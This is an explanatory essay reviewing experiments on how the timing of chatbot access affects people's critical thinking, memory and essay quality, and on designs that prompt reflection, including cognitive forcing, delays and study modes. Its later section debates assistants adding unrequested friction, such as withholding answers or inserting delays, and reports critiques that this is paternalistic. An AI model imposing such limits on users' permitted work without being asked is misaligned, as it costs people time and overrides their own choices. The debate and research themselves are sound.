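Starting with a chatbot seems to help people argue a case when they have too little time to read the evidence, but it may hold them back when they have plenty. The main evidence comes from *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, an experiment in which Jiayin Zhi, Harsh Kumar and Mina Lee varied how long people had for a task and when they could use a chatbot. Swaroop and colleagues had already studied AI help given before or after people made their own initial decision under a deadline, but only for single recommendations. An essay gives people many more ways to use AI, such as for reading, planning, drafting or a final check.

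### A council decision with seven documents

Participants played members of a city council. A company called Hallman had contaminated the local water and was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept, and write an essay explaining their reasons. They could draw only on seven documents:

- a map of the contaminated areas
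- a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs
- a newspaper report of a heated town meeting
- a pamphlet from a campaign group that opposed the offer
- a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity
- a resolution from a trade union that supported the offer
- an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday

In a pilot study, people with no time limit took 20 minutes on average, and further pilots confirmed that 10 minutes felt rushed and 30 did not. Zhi and colleagues then randomly assigned 393 American adults to one of these two limits and to have a chatbot for the first third of the time (early access), the last third (late access), the whole time (continuous access) or not at all. Early access therefore lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds under the shorter limit and 10 minutes under the longer one.

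The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using only the seven documents. Everyone worked until the timer ran out, so the chatbot could change how people used their time but not how long they worked.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each explicit reference to a document and each comment on whether a source could be trusted. They lost a point for each invented claim, writing error or repeated argument. An essay with four valid arguments, one reference to a document and one writing error would score 4. The score depends mostly on how many valid arguments the writer found, and it is a poor measure of whether the decision was wise.

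### Essay scores with 10 and 30 minutes

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Continuous | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

*Average essay scores, adjusted for participants' use of and attitudes to AI, and their confidence in it and in their own critical thinking.*

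The extra 20 minutes raised scores by three or four points for people who began on their own, but by only about one point for people who had the chatbot from the start. The interaction between access timing and time limit was statistically significant (F(3,381) = 6.39, *p* < 0.001), which is good evidence that the effect of access timing depends on how much time people have.

The evidence is weaker on which timing is best at each time limit. With 10 minutes, people with late access scored significantly lower than those with early or continuous access, but no other pair of scores differed significantly. So the experiment doesn't show that starting with a chatbot is better than having none, even for people in a hurry.

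When people had 30 minutes, essay scores did not differ significantly between any two conditions. The abstract says that chatbot access from the start "impaired" performance when people had sufficient time, but the results section calls this a trend, which is more accurate.

The trend is still worth considering. Among people given 30 minutes, those with continuous access scored 1.05 points lower than those without AI. Based on the reported standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 2.2 points to a very small gain. The evidence looks stronger when groups are combined. The two groups that started with the chatbot averaged 4.61 and the two that started alone averaged 5.77, a gap nearly three times its standard error. But this is a rough calculation that groups the conditions after the results are known, so it deserves less weight than a planned comparison.

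The chatbot was also a poor substitute for time. People without AI scored 3.01 points lower with 10 minutes than with 30. With 10 minutes, people with early access scored 1.05 points higher than people without AI, and those with continuous access scored 0.74 points higher. If we take these differences at face value, early access made up for only about a third of the points lost to the shorter deadline, and continuous access for about a quarter.

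Late access was of little use to people with 10 minutes, probably because it came when they needed to finish writing. In this group, 38 percent reported using the chatbot little or not at all, and people added an average of only 0.68 arguments while they had it. It is less clear why they scored lower than people with no chatbot. Some may have put off work until help arrived, or spent their last minutes reading replies, but the difference could also be due to chance.

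With 10 minutes, people with early access made 1.14 more valid arguments than those with late access but scored 1.94 points more, so the number of arguments accounts for only part of the gap. The rest must come from penalties and from points for using sources. A chatbot that helps people write cleaner sentences could raise this score without improving anyone's reasoning.

### A less one-sided essay

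Late access did benefit people with 30 minutes. Zhi and colleagues measured "myside bias", the tendency to argue for one's own side and neglect the other, as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. An essay with five arguments against the offer and one in favour scores 4.

With 30 minutes, people with late access and people without AI made about the same number of valid arguments (5.25 and 5.12), but those with late access had a significantly lower bias score (3.42 compared with 4.41, *p* < 0.05). If every argument counted for one side or the other, the average essay written without AI had about 4.8 arguments on its main side and 0.4 on the other. Essays written with late access were still heavily one-sided, but less so, with about 4.3 arguments on the main side and 0.9 on the other.

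People with continuous access had a bias score of 3.34, also significantly lower than that of people without AI, but they made only 4.42 arguments on average. The same calculation gives about 3.9 arguments on the main side and 0.5 on the other, so their lower score came mostly from making fewer arguments for their own view.

To see how late access helped, the researchers compared each person's essay just before the chatbot became available with the final version. Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, 15 made their essays less one-sided. Eight of these had at first argued only against the offer, and they added an average of about two arguments in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

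One of them had already decided and written an essay, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept. The chatbot listed pros and cons, including that the offer would bring a clear end to the city's obligations. The participant then added a sentence on the "pros of accepting", with wording close to the chatbot's. The participant may have reconsidered the decision or may just have added a sentence, but the bias score would fall either way.

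A lower score is also not always better, because a fair reading of the evidence may strongly favour one side. But every group had the same documents, and people with late access found arguments that others tended to leave out.

### What people remembered

After finishing the essay, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory. They earned one point for each correct summary and half a point for a partly correct one. With 10 minutes, every group scored about 2. With 30 minutes, people without AI scored 2.99, compared with 2.56 for late access, 2.23 for early access and 2.03 for continuous access.

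Only the difference between continuous access and no AI was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05); the difference between early access and no AI was marginal (*p* < 0.1). People who had the chatbot for the full 30 minutes remembered about as much as people who worked alone for 10. This resembles the finding in other experiments that people perform worse unaided after using AI, though here the test covered only memory of a few documents shortly after reading them.

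People with continuous access and 30 minutes were also worse than people without AI at judging which documents were trustworthy (34.0 percent correct compared with 44.3 percent). This result is harder to interpret because some of the official answers are debatable. The union's resolution in favour of the offer counts as trustworthy and the campaign group's pamphlet against it counts as untrustworthy, although both groups had a position to defend.

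The timing of chatbot access did not significantly affect how well people distinguished true statements about the case from false ones, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have weakened their grasp of basic facts. Timing also had no significant effect on how people rated their own critical thinking, so those who found fewer arguments may not have noticed.

### Why extra time added so little

Judging by the interaction logs, people who started with the chatbot seem to have done little further thinking of their own when they had more time. Zhi and colleagues compared the valid arguments in each essay with those in the chatbot's replies to its writer, and counted an argument as unique to the writer if the chatbot had not given it.

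| | Early | Continuous | Late | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique arguments gained from extra time | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| All valid arguments gained from extra time | 0.84 | 1.16 | 2.67 | 2.09 |
| Valid arguments in the chatbot's replies, 10 minutes | 2.72 | 3.52 | 2.28 | – |
| Valid arguments in the chatbot's replies, 30 minutes | 4.16 | 6.73 | 3.65 | – |

*Averages per person. Gains compare people who had 30 minutes with people who had 10.*

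The first row probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. An argument did not count as unique if the chatbot also mentioned it, even if the person had thought of it herself. With continuous access, people given 30 minutes received almost twice as many arguments from the chatbot as people given 10, so more of their own ideas would have overlapped with its replies by chance. For people without AI, every argument was unique by definition. In the second row, which doesn't have this problem, people who started alone still gained at least about twice as much from the extra time.

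Given 30 minutes, people with continuous access to the chatbot received an average of 6.73 valid arguments in its replies but included only 4.42 in their essays. If they had copied every argument it gave them, they would have made more arguments than people without AI did.

With 30 minutes, people with continuous access also went back to fewer documents while writing, an average of 2.42 compared with 3.63 for people without AI. No more than 15 percent of any group pasted in text from the chatbot. People who started with it most often used it to summarise documents and to check or clarify their contents. The researchers suggest that even this limited use anchored people to their first ideas about which documents and arguments mattered.

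The results for early access fit this explanation. When the task lasted 30 minutes, the early group had the chatbot for the first 10 and then worked alone for 20, which is as long as the late group worked alone before getting access. The early group scored 1.26 points lower than the late group, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the order does matter, giving people time to work alone may not be enough, because they may spend it developing ideas they already got from the chatbot.

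But people may also have stopped because they were satisfied. Someone who has a decent essay after 10 minutes might see little reason to reopen the documents, even if she could easily think of other arguments. Participants earned $12 an hour, and the researchers mention no bonus for better essays. Paying people for each valid argument would help separate these explanations. If satisfaction is the problem, payment should help people who started with the chatbot catch up, as payment and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers. It should help less if people are anchored.

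### How far the results apply

The experiment used one task with limits of 10 and 30 minutes, so we can't tell from it exactly when starting with a chatbot stops being useful. If scores rose in a straight line between the two limits, people with continuous access would do better than people without AI up to about 18 minutes, and worse after that. This is close to the 20 minutes that people in the pilot took when they had no limit. However, scores may not rise in a straight line, and the estimate is very imprecise. The switch could also come much earlier or later for another task.

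Early access to the chatbot lasted three times as long for people with 30 minutes as for people with 10, so the experiment varied the amount of access as well as the time pressure. Among the 10-minute groups, the one with early access scored highest, but its score is also the least certain because it had only 39 people, compared with 48 to 52 in the other groups.

A language model graded most of the essays. One of the researchers also graded the essays of 100 participants, and agreed with the model 94.7 percent of the time about whether a particular argument was present. That agreement is good, but the model could still have a small bias. If it recognised arguments more readily when they were worded like a chatbot's, it would have scored chatbot users too high. The benefit of starting with AI under time pressure would then be smaller than it appears, and the harm of starting with AI when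 there is plenty of time would be larger.

GPT-4o is also no longer a leading model. A better chatbot might help rushed people more by producing a strong essay straight away. It is less clear that a better one would help people with 30 minutes, since they left out many of the good arguments GPT-4o gave them.

Perhaps the most important limit is that the researchers did not plant any errors. They found no case in their own tests or pilots where the chatbot misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore shows how people use a mostly accurate chatbot, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Starting with an unreliable chatbot could be harmful even when people have 10 minutes.

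Participants also had no stake in the town's water. Fu writes in a University of Chicago article that Zhi next wants to study high-stakes real-world decisions, such as how recruiters think when they use AI to hire people.

As a rule of thumb, the results suggest that the office worker should probably ask the chatbot for a summary first if her report on the two suppliers is due in ten minutes. If she has an hour, she could read the offers and draft a recommendation before asking the chatbot what she has missed. She should check the chatbot's totals in both cases, since nothing in the experiment suggests she can skip this.

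### Earlier studies in maths and writing

Two earlier lines of research also found advantages in working alone first, though neither imposed a tight deadline. In the first experiment in *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), about 1,200 people practising high-school maths had to attempt each problem either before or after seeing the correct answer. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-4. Everyone then took a test on similar problems without help.

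People who had seen explanations did better on the test than those who had seen only answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems first, but explanations also tended to help people who saw them before trying. EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, an education company's summary of the experiment, reports that among people who got explanations, those who tried first were over 10 percent more accurate than those who saw the answer first.

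According to the same summary, trying first also helped people who saw only the answers, so some of the benefit comes from practice itself and has little to do with AI. The experiment also can't show whether the advantage lasted, because it had only two practice problems and two test problems, with a one-minute break in between.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned less than people who saw correct explanations but more than people who saw only the correct answer. Perhaps a learner can pick up a useful method from an explanation with a mistake in it. That is of little use to someone who needs a correct answer, such as the office worker with her totals.

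*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of writing, measured how closely people's ideas resembled an AI's. The researchers asked 60 people to list ideas supporting a health claim, such as that putting urine on a jellyfish sting can make it worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The rest had to come up with at least three ideas of their own first.

People who started with GPT-4 submitted ideas that overlapped significantly more with its suggestions (a similarity score of 0.90 compared with 0.65, *p* = 0.006). They also felt less ownership of their ideas and less confidence in their creativity. They listed fewer ideas, 3.9 on average compared with 5.6, but this difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly.

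The difference in similarity is partly due to the study's design. Everyone in the second group had to write three ideas before seeing any of GPT-4's, so much of their list could not have come from it. They also spent about two minutes longer on the task, which may help explain why they listed more ideas. Qin and colleagues did not measure the quality of the ideas, so lower similarity isn't evidence of better arguments. Still, the results are consistent with those of the water-contamination experiment, where people who started alone seem to have developed more arguments the chatbot had not given them.

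These experiments measured different outcomes (learning, originality and the number of valid arguments), but they all show that people with enough time often benefit from starting alone. Only the water-contamination experiment tested whether starting alone also helps people in a hurry, and its results suggest that it doesn't.

### Whether waiting is enough

If late access helps because people first form their own ideas, a fixed delay may be a crude way to time access. Some people will be ready for the chatbot before the delay ends, and others may just wait without forming ideas. Two experiments tried to tailor access to each person.

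In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) trained software to decide when students should be able to use AI while working on a text. In a study of 105 students, those whose access the software controlled scored higher on a later test and judged their own performance more accurately than those with unrestricted access. Exploratory comparisons suggested that they also made fewer errors and took less time than students with no AI. This is promising evidence for limiting access at certain points, but we can't tell from the students' scores alone which of the software's decisions helped.

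*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether delay alone is enough. In an experiment with 398 people, one group's assistant acted as a tutor until the writer had stated a position and given at least one supporting claim. It could then write text for them. Another group's assistant gained the ability to write text at times copied from the first group, regardless of what the writer had written so far.

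Writers who unlocked the feature through their own work sent more prompts than those who got it on a copied schedule. In a later task without AI, they evaluated AI-written passages faster and spotted the flawed ones about as well. This suggests that what people do before they get help matters, as well as how long they wait. However, Su and colleagues recruited the copied-schedule group after the others, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Both groups could talk to the tutor from the start, so neither had to form its first ideas without AI.

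## Can an assistant prompt reflection, and what does that cost in time?

Some designs get people to examine an AI's answers more closely, but they take time. Most of the experiments had no deadline, so it is unclear how much these designs would help someone in a hurry.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where wrong diagnoses often result from bias or from combining information badly, not from a lack of knowledge. Doctors have tried to prevent these errors with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

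In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Earlier studies had found that explaining an AI's recommendations did not stop people from following wrong ones. The researchers suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. Some versions of the task showed its suggestion and explanation straight away. Three versions used cognitive forcing:

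- people had to click a button to see the suggestion
- people chose for themselves first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer (AI-after)
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
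| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best complete swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong choices by 16 points. When the AI had missed the right ingredient, cognitive forcing made people more than three times as likely to find it, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

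Cognitive forcing also did not improve decisions overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised the overall share of correct ingredients by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1 point. By this rough calculation, people with the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may never have clicked the button to see it.

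### Who benefits, and who objects

People tended to catch more of the AI's errors with the versions they liked and trusted less. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between what works and what users will accept, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex, though no more difficult. People may also have liked the AI less because they had caught its mistakes.

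The researchers also split participants by their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2 to 11 percent in the higher half and from 3 to 6 percent in the lower half, though the smaller rise could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

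However, both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent). Their benefits therefore differed little on this easier half of the task, and the researchers tested each group separately, which is weak evidence that the groups differ. The group that benefited more trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while the other group showed no such dislike. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might therefore accept, and benefit from, stricter versions.

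### The price of a pause

The 30-second wait is the only one of these designs whose added time is known. It adds half an hour over 60 questions, though people can use the wait to work out their own answer, as the researchers intended. The wait may also just impress them, since Tan and colleagues found that people rated a slower chatbot as more thoughtful.

A fixed pause becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 5 questions out of 100 wrong, and a 30-second wait on each question leads people to correct an additional 19 percent of its errors, as the forcing designs did on average. People would spend 50 minutes waiting and correct about one more error. If their accuracy also fell by 5 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, they would lose nearly five correct answers. These figures are rough, and people might behave differently with a better AI. Spending 50 minutes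 might still be worthwhile to catch a wrong diagnosis, but not to improve a recipe.

AI-after is the forcing design with the best evidence under a deadline. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, it slowed rushed participants by 14 seconds per puzzle compared with AI-before, and there was only weak evidence that it protected them from the effects of hurry.

### Judging defendants before or after the AI

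People may be better able to resist an AI's mistakes if they commit to their own judgement first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 Spanish participants, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating contradicted the witnesses in the last case. One group judged each defendant, then saw the AI's rating and either confirmed or changed their judgement. The other group saw the AI's rating before giving their own.

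When the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of the people who had not yet seen its rating judged the defendant correctly, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had. This is good evidence that the wrong rating misled people, but it doesn't show that judging first protects them, because the first group had not yet seen the bad advice. After they saw it, only 43.2 percent gave the correct rating, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2 percent at the same step.

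Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 gave the correct rating and 32 settled on "medium". The AI's mistake seems mostly to have pulled people towards the middle, so a researcher who counted only outright agreement with the AI would have missed most of the harm.

A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had much the same result, even though the witness statements were clearer. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average if they had not seen the AI's rating, and at 28 if they had. After both groups had seen the wrong ratings, 31.3 percent of those who had judged the cases before seeing them and 29.5 percent of the others got all three affected cases right.

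Judging first seems to have worked better in the meal experiment, perhaps because people could look at the picture again and see an ingredient that the AI had missed. Rereading a witness statement can't settle a question as clearly. Agudo and colleagues set no deadline and do not report how long people took, but a first judgement is an extra step. It wastes time if the final decision is no better, unless someone uses the first judgement in another way. The researchers suggest an arrangement in which the person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee examines any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, which would also take up other people's time.

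### Assistants that ask questions or object

An assistant can also ask a question instead of stating a fact. For example, a chatbot could ask the office worker which costs she expects to pay besides the goods, rather than telling her that its totals leave out delivery.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People were better at spotting flawed statements when an AI framed its information as questions than when it explained what was wrong or when they had no feedback. The questions helped more even though the explanations came from a system that was always right, and people could have judged every statement correctly by believing them.

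For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether questions help people catch an AI's mistakes. A question based on a false assumption could mislead people as much as a false answer. Answering a question also presumably takes longer than reading a verdict. The extra time could be a few seconds for someone who knows the subject and several minutes for someone who has to look things up. A rushed person may skip the question.

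An assistant can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an AI predict what a person would choose and explain how its own choice differed. For example, a chatbot might tell the office worker that the supplier with the lower unit price looks cheaper, but that delivery charges make it more expensive over three years. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's skill at deciding alone more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and decisions made with the AI were no less accurate.

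This design could suit people with little time, because they don't have to state their own answer first. But it depends on a good prediction. If the worker had never considered unit prices, the explanation would correct a mistake she hadn't made and give her more to read.

An assistant can go further and argue against what the user has decided. There is less evidence on this. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, late access to a chatbot made the essays of people who weren't rushed less one-sided, but they had to ask for the opposing arguments themselves. An objection takes only seconds to read, but dealing with it may mean redoing much of the work, which is a poor use of limited time unless the objection is right.

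### Study modes and self-assessment

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each added a study mode to their chatbots, which guides students with questions and hints instead of giving a finished answer straight away. Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which an ordinary chatbot lowered students' later exam scores but a specially built tutor that gave hints did not.

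*How to Design Around Cognitive Offloading* (Hardman, 2026) describes a larger trial by Ates, which tested a more modest change. For ten weeks, 1,176 first-year science students at four universities received different kinds of feedback on their drafts. In one group, an AI criticised each draft as soon as the student submitted it. In another, students first spent two minutes naming the draft's strongest and weakest points, something they were unsure about, and what they would revise first.

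On a test without AI weeks later, students who had assessed their own drafts did best, those who had feedback only from people came in between, and those who had received instant criticism did worst. Both AI groups used the same amount of AI, so the order of the steps seems to have mattered. Hardman is inconsistent about which group's drafts improved most in the short run, so the delayed test is the more useful result. About 40 percent of the lasting advantage reportedly came through students' own evaluation of their work. That figure is less certain than the advantage itself, because the researchers controlled which kind of feedback students received but not how well they evaluated their work.

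Two minutes is little time for a student who has spent an evening on a draft, but it is a fifth of the time left for a worker whose report is due in ten minutes. The trial doesn't show that the worker would gain anything before the deadline.

Students may also avoid such help when they are busy. Hardman describes a study in which Cui and colleagues reviewed 120 real AI conversations with the 24 students who had held them. Students used AI to replace their own thinking 64.6 percent of the time when working towards deadlines and grades, compared with 5.3 percent when exploring something out of interest. The study can't separate the effect of deadlines from that of grades, and the students had chosen different tasks in each case. Still, it suggests that many would switch off a study mode just before an assignment was due. No published trial seems to have tested a study mode under different deadlines.

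### What developers say they want

Developers must decide how their chatbots behave when a user hasn't chosen a mode. OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

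OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. That could be a reason for an assistant to teach, but OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and a person in a hurry usually wants an answer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's most direct passage on reflection. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval. It also warns against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants, which it thinks risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, if someone might later regret sending an angry email,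 the model can raise this when appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

The angry email is an easy case, because asking one question takes seconds and nobody can unsend the email. OpenAI's phrase "when appropriate" doesn't settle harder cases, such as whether to question a worker's assumptions five minutes before her deadline. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

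Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. One default is that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This matters for reflection because a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user gives her no reason to reconsider. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of the company's aims than of how ChatGPT behaves.

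Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants for Claude, deals with dependence more directly. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude for some tasks, and asks whether they would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Someone who wants help with code may not want to learn programming, although some people do. Mowshowitz contrasts the two companies' approaches, describing the Spec as principles and rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. But their positions on this question are similar, since both companies want an assistant to consider a person's deeper aims without overruling her.

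### The dispute over friction

Some people think an assistant should protect its users' abilities even if they haven't asked it to. Their best argument is that users often can't see what they are losing, so they can hardly ask for protection. People who copied answers to fraction problems had no reason to worry until the AI was gone, and chatbot users tend to feel more confident than their accuracy justifies. Hardman argues that most learners hand over their thinking if left alone, so good use of AI has to be designed. A product that gives instant answers isn't neutral, because its designers have made one way of working much easier than the others.

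The opposing view is that unrequested friction is paternalistic. Adults hand over work to accountants and mechanics all the time, and nobody thinks an accountant should quiz her clients before filing their tax returns. Withholding an answer also delays the user for an uncertain benefit later. The delay is hardest on people with the least time, such as a nurse at the end of a shift, who may already know how to do the task. Friction may also fail, because an annoyed user can paste the question into another chatbot. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adopt systems with cognitive forcing.

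The two sides disagree less about students. A student who asks for the answer to an exercise usually wants to pass a course meant to teach her the method, so there is a good argument that a hint serves her own aim. That argument is much weaker for the office worker, who may never compare suppliers again.

They also tend to have different kinds of friction in mind. Withholding an answer for 30 seconds delays everyone equally, whether or not the answer is wrong. A note under the totals saying that they exclude delivery takes a few seconds to read, and it respects the user's choice because she can ignore it. Someone could consistently oppose the delay and want the note. But people may ignore a short warning, as most did with the planted instruction in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

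### Adapting to the deadline, the stakes and the aim

An obvious compromise is to prompt reflection only where it is likely to be worth the time. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving the most effective forcing designs for the small share of cases where they should substantially improve the decision, based on how uncertain the AI is and how much the user enjoys thinking. It would make sense to consider deadlines and stakes too.

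If the worker had ten minutes left, the chatbot would give her the totals at once, with a line about delivery. If she had an hour, it might offer to let her make her own estimate first. If she had said she was training to be a buyer, it could ask her which costs to include before calculating anything.

To prompt reflection well, an assistant would need to know several things that users rarely mention. It would need to know how much time the user has, and a short, hurried message is poor evidence of a deadline because many people always type that way. It would also need to know how much harm a mistake could do, and to whom, since the same question about a drug dose could come from a student revising for an exam or a nurse at a bedside. Finally, it would need to know the user's aim, which may change from one task to the next, and how much thinking the user has already done, because a worker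 who has spent all morning on the price lists doesn't need to be told to think first.

The assistant's chance of being wrong may be the hardest thing to judge, particularly if it gives wrong answers with high confidence. If a system usually interrupts people over correct answers, they will also learn to click past its warnings.

An assistant could get some of this information from earlier conversations. Constantin reports that OpenAI's revised Spec adds guidance on using past chats and memories to understand what people want. But an assistant that infers from someone's history that she should practise her arithmetic is close to the paternalism that OpenAI warns against, and many people would not want a chatbot to keep a record of their weaknesses.

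An assistant could simply ask whether the user wants help thinking or just an answer, though asking takes time too. Asking before every answer would annoy people, so it would be better to let them set a default, such as "teach me" or "just answer", and override it with a word when they are rushed. Some would choose "just answer" and never change it. Others would claim to have a deadline to avoid the questions, and an assistant that has to respect their choices would have little reason to argue.
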